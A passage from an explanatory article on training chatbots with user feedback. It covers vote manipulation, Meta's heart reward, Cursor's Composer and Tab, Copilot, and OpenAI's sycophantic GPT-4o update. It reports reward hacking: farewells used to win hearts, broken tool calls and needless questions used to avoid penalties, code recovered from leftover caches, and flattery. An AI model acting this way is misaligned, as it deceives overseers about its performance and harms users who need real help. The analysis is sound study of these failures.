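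For example, suppose five users want a chatbot to describe images at levels of detail 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3. If one of the users who wants level 3 exaggerates by asking for 100, the average jumps from 2.6 to 22, but the median stays at 3. The median would also stay at 3 if that user were blind and really needed the extra detail. The method must also estimate each rater's preferences separately, which is difficult when most users rarely vote.

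Weighting votes by a user's reputation is a milder version of Meta's filter. When all the simulated users were honest, the filter that had worked best against ordinary trolls raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%. But those users always gave the correct label. In a real product, a nurse might mark down medical answers that most people like, and a system that measures reputation by agreement with the majority would then give her votes less weight. New users have no reputation, so their corrections would count for less at first. An attacker could also build up a good reputation before starting to lie.

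Limits on how many votes each account can contribute would make the one-person attack harder. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates the cost of rigging Chatbot Arena's rankings as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{preparation}},$$

where $N$ is the number of actions the attacker needs, $m$ the limit per account, and the other terms are the costs of an account, an action and the initial preparation. With a limit of five votes, 100 dishonest votes would take 20 accounts. Requiring a phone number or an existing social media profile makes each account more expensive, but people may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. Bursztein notes that limits of this kind have helped create a black market in accounts. They don't slow training down, but they do discard information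 from the most active honest users. A translator who reports 200 errors in a rarely used language would have the same influence as someone who votes five times.

Outlier detection looks for accounts with unusual voting patterns. In simulations of Chatbot Arena, it caught attackers who promoted one model and voted randomly on the others, but attackers who copied the public ranking in their other votes easily avoided it. The researchers could catch these attackers by publishing slightly inaccurate rankings, but everyone else would see the inaccurate rankings too. At the threshold the researchers used, the test would also flag about 1% of ordinary users by chance. If a million honest users and 100 attackers voted, it would flag about 10,000 honest users, so even if it caught every attacker, about 99% of the flagged accounts would be honest. Honest users with unusual preferences would be flagged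 at a higher rate.

Human review had a larger effect on BlenderBot's data than filtering did. A reward model trained on 22,928 annotator labels reached 88.8% accuracy, and adding the filtered user votes raised this only to 89.2%. The comparison favours annotators because accuracy was measured against other annotators' labels. Review takes time and money, and it brings back the limitations that user feedback was supposed to overcome. An annotator can look up whether the stock market crashed, but may not recognise insecure code or know why an answer failed to help a particular person. A company could save time by reviewing only votes that affect factual claims or code, though someone would still have to identify them.

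Delaying retraining gives a company time to run all these checks. Meta retrained BlenderBot in large batches, whereas Cursor retrains within hours. A company that waits can look for accounts that voted together. It can also run two checks that Bursztein recommends, comparing the new model with the old one on the same requests and testing the new model on a trusted set of examples. Either check can miss a falsehood that nobody thought to test for. Waiting also makes on-policy data stale and holds up honest corrections. If hundreds of users suddenly vote for answers saying that the stock market has crashed, they may be lying or they may have just read the news. A week later the company can easily tell which, but if the users were right, its chatbot will have given everyone else the old answer all week.

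## Live tests at Meta and Cursor: gains and reward hacking in production

Feedback can teach a model the wrong behavior even when nobody is trying to corrupt it. Meta and Cursor both trained models on users' reactions and then ran A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives users different versions of a product and compares how they respond. Users responded better to the new versions in both companies' tests, but both companies also found reward hacking.

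The idea predates both systems. In 2023, Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, trained a reward model on users' behaviour to predict which messages would keep them engaged. The chatbot then wrote several candidate replies, and the system rejected the low-scoring ones. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention (the share of users who came back) rose by more than 30%. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, which reports these results, treats longer conversations as a sign of a better chatbot, but conversations would also get longer if a chatbot were merely hard to leave.

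### Why Meta chose hearts

People using the Meta AI chatbot could press and hold on a message to add a heart. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They tested the link to satisfaction by checking whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after they started. Users whose rate of giving hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and the same increase in thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds. The figures are adjusted for how many prompts each person wrote on the first day, but they are still correlations. Someone who enjoys chatting with an AI may both give more hearts and come back more often.

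The hearts were concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation on a friendly note.

Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict whether a message would get a heart, based on the message and up to ten earlier turns. Only about 1,000 of a random million messages would have had hearts, so Meta added more of these until they made up 10% of the million training examples. On later conversations, this reward model scored a message with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. Meta treated every message without a heart as a negative example in training, even though silence is hard to interpret.

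The reward model also gave lower scores to some valid refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a message that turns them down. Han and colleagues tried to filter out these examples with a simple safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they kept them and relied on a separate safety reward to correct the bias. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

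Unlike annotators' comparisons, each heart belongs to a separate conversation, so the reward model isn't trained on which of two answers to the same prompt people prefer. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired responses from Anthropic and kept only one response from each pair, labelled good or bad. A reward model trained on these single responses was only 3% less accurate at ranking answers than one trained on the pairs. The labels still came from people who had compared two answers, so the experiment measured the effect of losing the pairs, not of replacing annotators with users.

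### How well the reward model predicted hearts

Before using the reward model for training, Meta checked whether it could predict how users would react to a new chatbot. Meta took ten versions of the chatbot that it had not trained to win hearts, calculated the average reward model score for each on 10,000 prompts, and compared these scores with changes in how often users gave hearts during A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, but with only ten versions, a standard calculation puts the plausible range at about 0.80 to 0.99. The published chart has no numbers on its axes, so readers can't tell how much the versions differed.

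Han and colleagues recommend using such a score to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They say the score alone mainly captures positive tone.

A score that predicts reactions to ordinary chatbots may stop predicting them accurately once a chatbot is trained to raise it. Meta tested this by training three versions of a larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses and was trained on the one with the highest score. Two reward models based on annotators' judgements scored helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every version, and only the weight on predicted hearts varied.

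| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average predicted-heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in heart rate in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

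The predicted score rose by 18% in the moderate version and 33% in the aggressive one. Actual hearts rose less, but they also rose more in the aggressive version than in the moderate one, so the reward model remained a useful predictor of hearts even after training had optimized for its score.

### What the 28% increase means

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each. The baseline received about 1,000 hearts per million messages, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the increase over the baseline is 0.7% to 19% for the moderate version and 19% to 37% for the aggressive version.

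These intervals are probably too narrow. Han and colleagues assigned each user to one version but calculated the uncertainty as if every prompt were independent, even though a few enthusiastic users may give many of the hearts. If this raised the variance by 17%, the moderate result would no longer be statistically significant at the 5% level. The aggressive result is much more secure, because the variance would have to be about nine times higher for it to lose significance.

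The extra hearts may not mean that users were more satisfied. Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, but Han and colleagues report no retention results from this test. The correlation suggests that any effect on retention would be tiny. A heart rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, but the aggressive version raised the rate by only 0.028 points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, that increase would raise the odds by only about 0.02%.

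Han and colleagues write that training raised hearts by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but their figures show losses in both. They report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary. The score itself fell by 0.07 in the moderate version and 0.25 in the aggressive one. Under the standard reward model formula from the first section, an annotator would prefer the higher-scoring of two answers about 52% of the time if their scores differed by 0.07, and about 56% of the time if they differed by 0.25. Unsafe answers rose by roughly 13 or 14 per 1,000 test prompts in both versions. Part of that rise may be chance, which is hard to judge because Han and colleagues don't report how many prompts they used.

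### "Sending Love"

The trained chatbots changed most visibly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. The length of their messages hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The aggressive version also began to overuse farewells such as "bye, sending love!". In one conversation, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. When another user said hello, one high-scoring response was to say it had been nice chatting and wish them a wonderful day. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The moderate version used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, but Han and colleagues classify only the aggressive version as visibly hacking its reward because the moderate version didn't repeat its goodbyes.

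In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people tend to give hearts when a pleasant conversation is ending. The reward model learned this association without the reason for it, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye more often.

The farewells probably account for little of the 28% increase. The share of messages containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. If such messages still got twice as many hearts as average, the extra ones would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the increase must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone. That part is harder to judge than the unwanted goodbyes, which are easy to count, because researchers can't easily tell welcome warmth from flattery.

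Han and colleagues found that reducing the weight on hearts was a practical way to limit the problem. They also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer scores highly for helpfulness. When the two scores are added together, an answer's charm can make up for its lack of helpfulness, and a minimum helpfulness score would prevent this.

### Cursor's Tab: when to show nothing

Cursor's autocomplete system gets a more direct signal than hearts, since a programmer either accepts a suggestion or doesn't. Under the simplified reward from the first section (0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing), a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average of

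$$0.75\times0.4-0.25\times0.6=0.15,$$

while one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. At the 25% threshold, three rejected suggestions cancel out one accepted one.

Cursor chose that threshold, which couldn't have been derived from users' behaviour. Rewards of $1-t$ for acceptance and $-t$ for rejection give a threshold of $t$, so a company more worried about interruptions could choose 0.5 and –0.5. Jackson and colleagues say that the real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of a suggestion. Without that adjustment, a suggestion that closes a bracket would earn the same reward as one that completes a function.

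In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a competing coding assistant, used a separate small model to filter out unwanted suggestions. The model calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to make fewer bad suggestions. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release each checkpoint and collect the data for the next update.

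The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the total number of accepted suggestions barely changed:

$$0.79\times1.28\approx1.01.$$

Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300. The new one would make 790, of which users would accept 303. Rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to 487. Users got about as much accepted code with fewer interruptions, which is what the reward was meant to achieve. The figures don't measure whether the accepted code was better.

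### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which can read files, run commands and edit many parts of a program to complete a task. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor trained it on users' responses:

1. The editor records how people respond to the current checkpoint, usually within an hour of an edit.
2. Cursor converts billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from these interactions into rewards.
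3. The training system calculates a change to the model's weights.
4. Cursor tests the new checkpoint and, if it passes, releases it to start the next cycle.

The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers, according to the company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

In A/B tests, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the original rates, the number of users or the margins of error. If 10% of requests had previously led to a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative fall of 3.13% would mean about three fewer per 1,000 requests. This gain is modest, but such gains could add up if a company can repeat them several times a day.

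Live training has practical limits. Developers can compare 16 or 128 attempts at the same task in a simulation, but a user's request produces only one. In Sequoia Capital's interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for Composer's training, added that a strange response wastes only some computing time in a simulation but reaches a real person in live training. Cursor's Federico Cassano said the company couldn't build a model from scratch through live training because nobody would use it while it was bad. Cursor therefore trained Composer in simulations first and then refined it with live feedback.

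### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer reads files and runs commands by making tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format. Cursor's training system originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided negative rewards.

Discarding examples with broken calls means that training never penalizes the model for making them. When an ordinary attempt fails, training makes it less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else the model could do, and broken calls can gain some of it.

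An invented example shows how this could also distort a company's statistics. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60 of 100 tasks, earning 1 for each success and −1 for each failure. Its average reward is 0.2. If it makes broken calls on 30 of the tasks it would have failed and the system discards them, the average becomes

$$\frac{60-10}{70}\approx0.71,$$

although it still completes only 60 tasks. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

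Composer then learned to avoid penalties in a subtler way, by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written.

Suppose a good edit earns a reward of 1, a bad one −1, and a question 0. If an edit has probability $p$ of being good, its average reward is $2p-1$. At $p=0.4$, this is −0.2, so asking a question earns more than editing, even if the user's answer won't help. If the answer raises $p$ only to 0.45, asking another question still earns more than editing. With on-policy data, a model that stops attempting difficult edits no longer gets feedback that could help it improve at them.

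Tab also gets zero reward for making no suggestion, but that is desirable because the user didn't ask for one. In Composer, a needless question delays something the user has asked for.

Jackson and colleagues say a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask questions never reversed. Without intervention, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, but don't explain the quirk or the exact change.

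One possible solution is to subtract a small penalty for each question and credit the question with the reward for the edit that follows. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad edit scores −1, and the penalty is 0.3. If a vague request gives an immediate edit only a 20% chance of being good, editing scores −0.6 on average. If the user's answer would raise that chance to 90%, asking first scores $0.8-0.3=0.5$. If the chance is 40% with or without an answer, asking lowers the average score from −0.2 to −0.5. This reward favours useful questions over useless ones, provided the model can't end the task without making an edit.

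### Later models at Cursor and GitHub

Cursor's later reports put more emphasis on simulations. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes training the model in environments that imitated real sessions and watching for unwanted habits. When the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or doing everything through the command line, the researchers could add rewards to discourage it. Cassano said after the release that live training was continuing as well. Cursor was trying to shorten the cycle for the time being, but expected to lengthen it as Composer took on longer tasks.

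In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reported using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. It also described a way to correct one mistake within a long session. A single reward for hundreds of thousands of tokens, or a user's angry follow-up, gives little information about which step went wrong. Cursor inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities. It then trained the model to behave that way without the hint.

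Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (July 2026) described another use of customer data. Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained the model on trillions of tokens that included people's interactions with code and coding agents, and ran reinforcement learning in specially built environments. For the next major version, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* described a longer reinforcement learning run, weighted towards problems that take many hours.

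The announcements of Composer 2.5, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7 don't mention Composer's live training loop, so it is unclear whether Cursor still uses it. SpaceX has also completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the product became Grok Build in November.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), from Microsoft, describes a less direct use of product feedback. The reward combined a language model's judgments of suggested edits with fixed checks, such as whether the code still compiled. The researchers used records of which suggestions people had accepted or dismissed to improve the judge's instructions. In each round, they compared the judge's verdicts with users' choices, and an AI agent revised the instructions after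 studying examples of agreement and disagreement. After 24 rounds, the judge wrongly rejected 8.4% fewer suggestions and wrongly approved 1.1% fewer, at least on the examples used for tuning.

This puts a written standard between the user's action and the reward. Engineers can read the judge's instructions and remove a bad rule, which is much harder when the rule is hidden in a reward model's weights. But if users regularly accept insecure code, the agent revising the instructions may still learn to approve it.

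### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, because the reward depends on every part of the system that collects and scores users' behaviour. But they expect real users to object to cheating, so they argue that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

Cursor's own examples only partly support this. Users could easily see Composer's needless questions, but Cursor says it caught the problem through monitoring, not user complaints. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the broken tool calls. They also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but reward hacking happens when the reward doesn't capture what users want.

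At Meta, users gave more hearts to the version that hacked its reward. Hearts recorded only approval, and about 99.9% of messages received none, so a missing heart did not show that a premature goodbye had annoyed someone. The researchers found the problem by reading conversations and counting words.

Microsoft's tests are the clearest example of a fault that didn't show up in live data. An early version of the new Copilot model often wrote the right code in the wrong place. For example, it might put a password field before the email field when the user had been adding it after. An A/B test found no statistically significant decline in any of the measures meant to protect users, but employees noticed the errors when they used the product. Some customers must have seen misplaced code too, but their reactions didn't change the averages enough for the test to detect.

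The researchers added corrected examples and a second judge that checked only for this error. They also created 19 test cases covering important behaviours that had gone wrong before, so they could quickly reject checkpoints that repeated those mistakes.

Developers can also catch reward hacks in simulated training. Composer 2.5 had to rebuild features that Cursor had deleted from programs. Once, it found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the missing code. Another time, it reconstructed an outside library from its compiled files. Cursor found these hacks by using AI agents to monitor the training, and no customers saw the results.

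The bug-report argument is therefore strongest when users can see a failure and object to it, and the company examines their objections. It is much weaker for a security hole in code that appears to work, because a programmer who keeps the edit raises Composer's measured success.

### What company A/B tests can and cannot show

A/B tests can show whether a model version caused a change in user behaviour, which conversation logs can't. Users are assigned to versions at random, so the groups differ only by chance, and a large enough difference in their behaviour must come from the version they received. The participants are also real people with their own tasks, unlike the simulated users who rewarded manipulation in earlier experiments. The results at Meta and Cursor are therefore good evidence that training on product feedback can change how users respond.

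The company decides which responses to count. Copilot's tests measured how much accepted code remained after 30 seconds and after five minutes. Those measurements can show that someone immediately regretted a suggestion, but not that it caused a fault the next day. Cursor doesn't say how long an edit had to last to count as persisting.

Most of Copilot's tests ran for at least a week. The shortest lasted five days, and some lasted 14. Neither Meta nor Cursor reports how long its tests ran. A test of a week or two can't show whether people gradually get used to flattery or stop checking code. Frequent model updates make long tests harder, because the checkpoint being tested may soon be out of date.

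Measuring many outcomes creates false alarms. Microsoft's researchers list about a dozen measures and don't adjust their significance levels for the number of comparisons. If 12 measures were independent and a new model changed none of them, the chance of at least one apparently significant result at the 5% level would be

$$1-0.95^{12}\approx46\%.$$

The final Copilot model and its new interface settings reduced dismissed suggestions by 10.06%, but the reduction was no longer significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers warn that failing to find a significant decline doesn't prove that two versions are equally good.

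In another Copilot test, the model stayed the same, but the editor stopped showing suggestions again after users had ignored them. Dismissals fell by 22.40%, more than twice the reduction from the final model and its settings. If a company trained on dismissals, a change to the interface could therefore substantially change its training signal.

Users can also interfere with an experiment. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes an A/B test at Google that compared ordinary Gemini with a version fine-tuned for the company. The customised version needed 23% fewer iterations per turn. Some engineers looked for ways around the experiment to get the customised version back, which suggests that they valued it. But if the people who most disliked ordinary Gemini managed to leave that group, the results from the remaining users would make ordinary Gemini look better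 than it was.

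## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a failure that testing on users did not catch

In April 2025, OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on a small number of users. The users liked it, so OpenAI released it to everyone, but withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had used people's approval both to train the new version and to decide whether to release it, so the test was unlikely to reveal that the approval was misleading.

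### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the week it withdrew the update. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't explain what the primary signal was.

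An invented example shows how changes that are harmless alone can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward takes 0.8 points off a flattering answer, and each of three changes makes flattery worth 0.3 points more. With any one change, flattery still loses 0.5 points. With all three, its net reward is

$$-0.8+3\times0.3=0.1,$$

so training starts to favour it. Engineers who tested each change separately would not see this coming.

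The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It told one mocking user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

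Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. This reduced the flattery quickly because it didn't require new weights. On Monday, it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The earlier version, which employees called GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't return to an even older version because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

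### How the update passed each check

The update generally did well on offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, in this case covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophantic behavior. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

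In the safety tests that could block a release, OpenAI looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users. It also checked answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide and health. A model that refuses to help criminals can pass such tests and still tell an ordinary user that a reckless decision is brave. OpenAI also measured deception and hallucination, but mainly to track its progress.

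OpenAI says that some of the expert testers who talk to each new model felt this one's behaviour was slightly off, but that they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate people and prolong conversations, and set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. The two accounts seem to differ on how clearly anyone named the problem before the release.

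OpenAI gave the A/B test more weight than these doubts. It had built many candidate versions, narrowed them to a handful by their scores for intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers of one candidate, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH because of these results and later called that decision wrong. Neither of OpenAI's reports gives the number of users, the length of the test or the size of the gains.

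### Why the A/B test was not independent of the training

In its A/B tests, OpenAI tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. Votes were therefore part of both HH's reward and the evidence for releasing it. If training teaches a model to win votes through flattery, new users will probably vote for the flattery too. The A/B test then shows that the training succeeded in winning votes, but not whether the answers got better.

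Suppose that 60% of votes on the old model's answers are thumbs-up. Candidate A raises this to 63% by giving better answers. Candidate B raises it to 65%, with one percentage point from better answers and four from flattery. The company picks B, and testing on ten times as many people would only make it more confident in that choice.

The reward and the test overlapped only partly. The test used new conversations, and OpenAI's reports don't mention side-by-side preferences or daily return as rewards for HH. The test could have caught a model that had learned to satisfy old votes but annoyed new users. But flattery can improve all of these measures, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Choosing between versions by how often people return can also favour versions that influence users, much as the outer loop did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

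A more independent test would have someone other than the user judge the same conversations. OpenAI later did something similar with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. According to its safety report, sycophancy in real conversations from early A/B tests was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 to 0.052. This kind of measurement covers what the tests of HH missed, but it loses its independence if a company also trains its model to score well on it.

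### Harm to users, and allegations in court

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are weak evidence about HH itself, because it was available for less than a week and the reporters describe harm throughout the spring and summer, when GG was the default again. They also can't show how many of these people would have had a crisis without ChatGPT.

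After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. That figure doesn't show that the chatbot caused their problems. An A/B test with 10,000 users would include only about seven such people, and some of them might even raise average usage by coming back every day.

Several lawsuits make stronger claims. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims that its products were safe. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states also present sycophancy as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. These are only allegations. OpenAI has acknowledged that it released HH despite testers' doubts, and the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley,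 told the Times that his team wanted to measure how often people used the product. Neither admission shows that anyone at OpenAI set out to make the model flattering.

### What OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, could block a release even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give expert testers more influence, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes and their known limitations. In its earlier report, it said it would revise its use of feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise in either report to stop using votes as a reward.

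Public evidence indicates that OpenAI followed through on testing. It measured sycophancy in GPT-5 and worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update in October 2025, after which it reported that responses falling short of its standards had become 65–80% less common. OpenAI's use of user feedback is harder to trace. In its release notes, OpenAI says that GPT-5.3 Instant, a 2026 model, "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and the flow of conversation. This could mean that OpenAI used users' votes as a reward, or only that its designers read complaints.

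The pressure to please users also continued. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many users protested that they had lost a friend or a creative partner, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. In October 2025, Turley told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

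OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though developers could still use it in their own products. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure somewhat understates its appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. Fortune (2026) quotes a podcast host who was receiving thousands of messages about the model while interviewing Altman. A company that listened only to its most vocal users would have withdrawn a flattering model in April 2025 and brought one back that August.

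### Do people prefer sycophantic answers?

Other companies are more likely to repeat OpenAI's mistake if most people like sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those whose actions it endorsed became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Across the experiments, people rated sycophantic answers 9–15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to return to the chatbot for similar questions.

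The choice of comparison may make flattery look more popular than it is. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have disliked being condemned more than they liked being flattered. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot for comparison, and explain that people often took neutral answers as approval.

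In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose one to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

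In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, participants consistently found the sycophantic chatbot more understanding and more helpful than the neutral one. However, they were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions in real life (5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70). A longer A/B test might therefore have continued to favour HH. OpenAI would have found this sort of drop in satisfaction only by asking people about their lives outside the chat.

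People may reward flattery only up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions with GPT-5.4-mini under one of four sets of instructions. One version put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were mildly or strongly sycophantic. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. But people were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with the default, rating them 3.76 and 4.41 out of 5.

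Neither sycophantic version received significantly better ratings than the default, which already agreed with users most of the time. This suggests that extra flattery may not have been the main reason HH won its A/B test, since HH also contained other improvements. But with only about 50 people per version, Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point. A company with millions of votes can detect much smaller differences and train on them.

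People also react differently to different kinds of sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants trusted chatbots less when the chatbots seemed obsequious (a correlation of about −0.3) and more when they seemed excited (about 0.25). Uncritical agreement was almost unrelated to trust. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), most participants who solved problems with a sycophantic chatbot and an ordinary one couldn't tell them apart and rated them equally helpful.

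These results suggest one reason why HH pleased its test users and then attracted ridicule. Its praise was so blatant that people recognised it as flattery once they began sharing examples. Within three days, their complaints exposed a problem that OpenAI's own tests had missed, which is a good reason to listen to users. But if HH had agreed with users just as readily in a more measured tone, they might not have complained.

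### Bad signal, wrong weight or missing test?

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in response to the second report that using thumbs-up data at all is risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. The preference studies support this concern, as do the simulations in which chatbots learned to manipulate a small minority of users. But models can become sycophantic without a reward based on product votes. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models from several companies endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One was a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, five months before HH.

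Lowe also understood OpenAI to be using votes as a reward for the first time, but this isn't certain. In its first report, OpenAI describes votes as an established part of how it shapes its models, while in the second it calls the reward "additional". OpenAI may have used votes in another way before, such as to select training examples. If the reward was new in April, it can't explain why GG was already sycophantic in March.

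Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI's teams traced the failure to giving too much weight to conversations that users had liked. If they are right, votes are useful when given less weight. That fits OpenAI's statement that the primary reward had kept sycophancy under control, and Meta's experience that reducing the weight on hearts limited reward hacking. But engineers can't tell which weight is safe unless they measure the behaviour that worries them. A weight that was safe for one update may also be too high for the next, as in the example with three changes.

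According to the reporters, OpenAI mainly concluded that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy. A decent test would probably have caught behaviour as blatant as HH's. But developers can only write tests for failures they have thought of, and standard sycophancy tests barely detected the manipulative chatbots in Williams and colleagues' simulations. The lack of a test also doesn't fully explain the failure, because OpenAI's testers had sensed that something was wrong and the company chose to trust users' approval over the testers' judgement.

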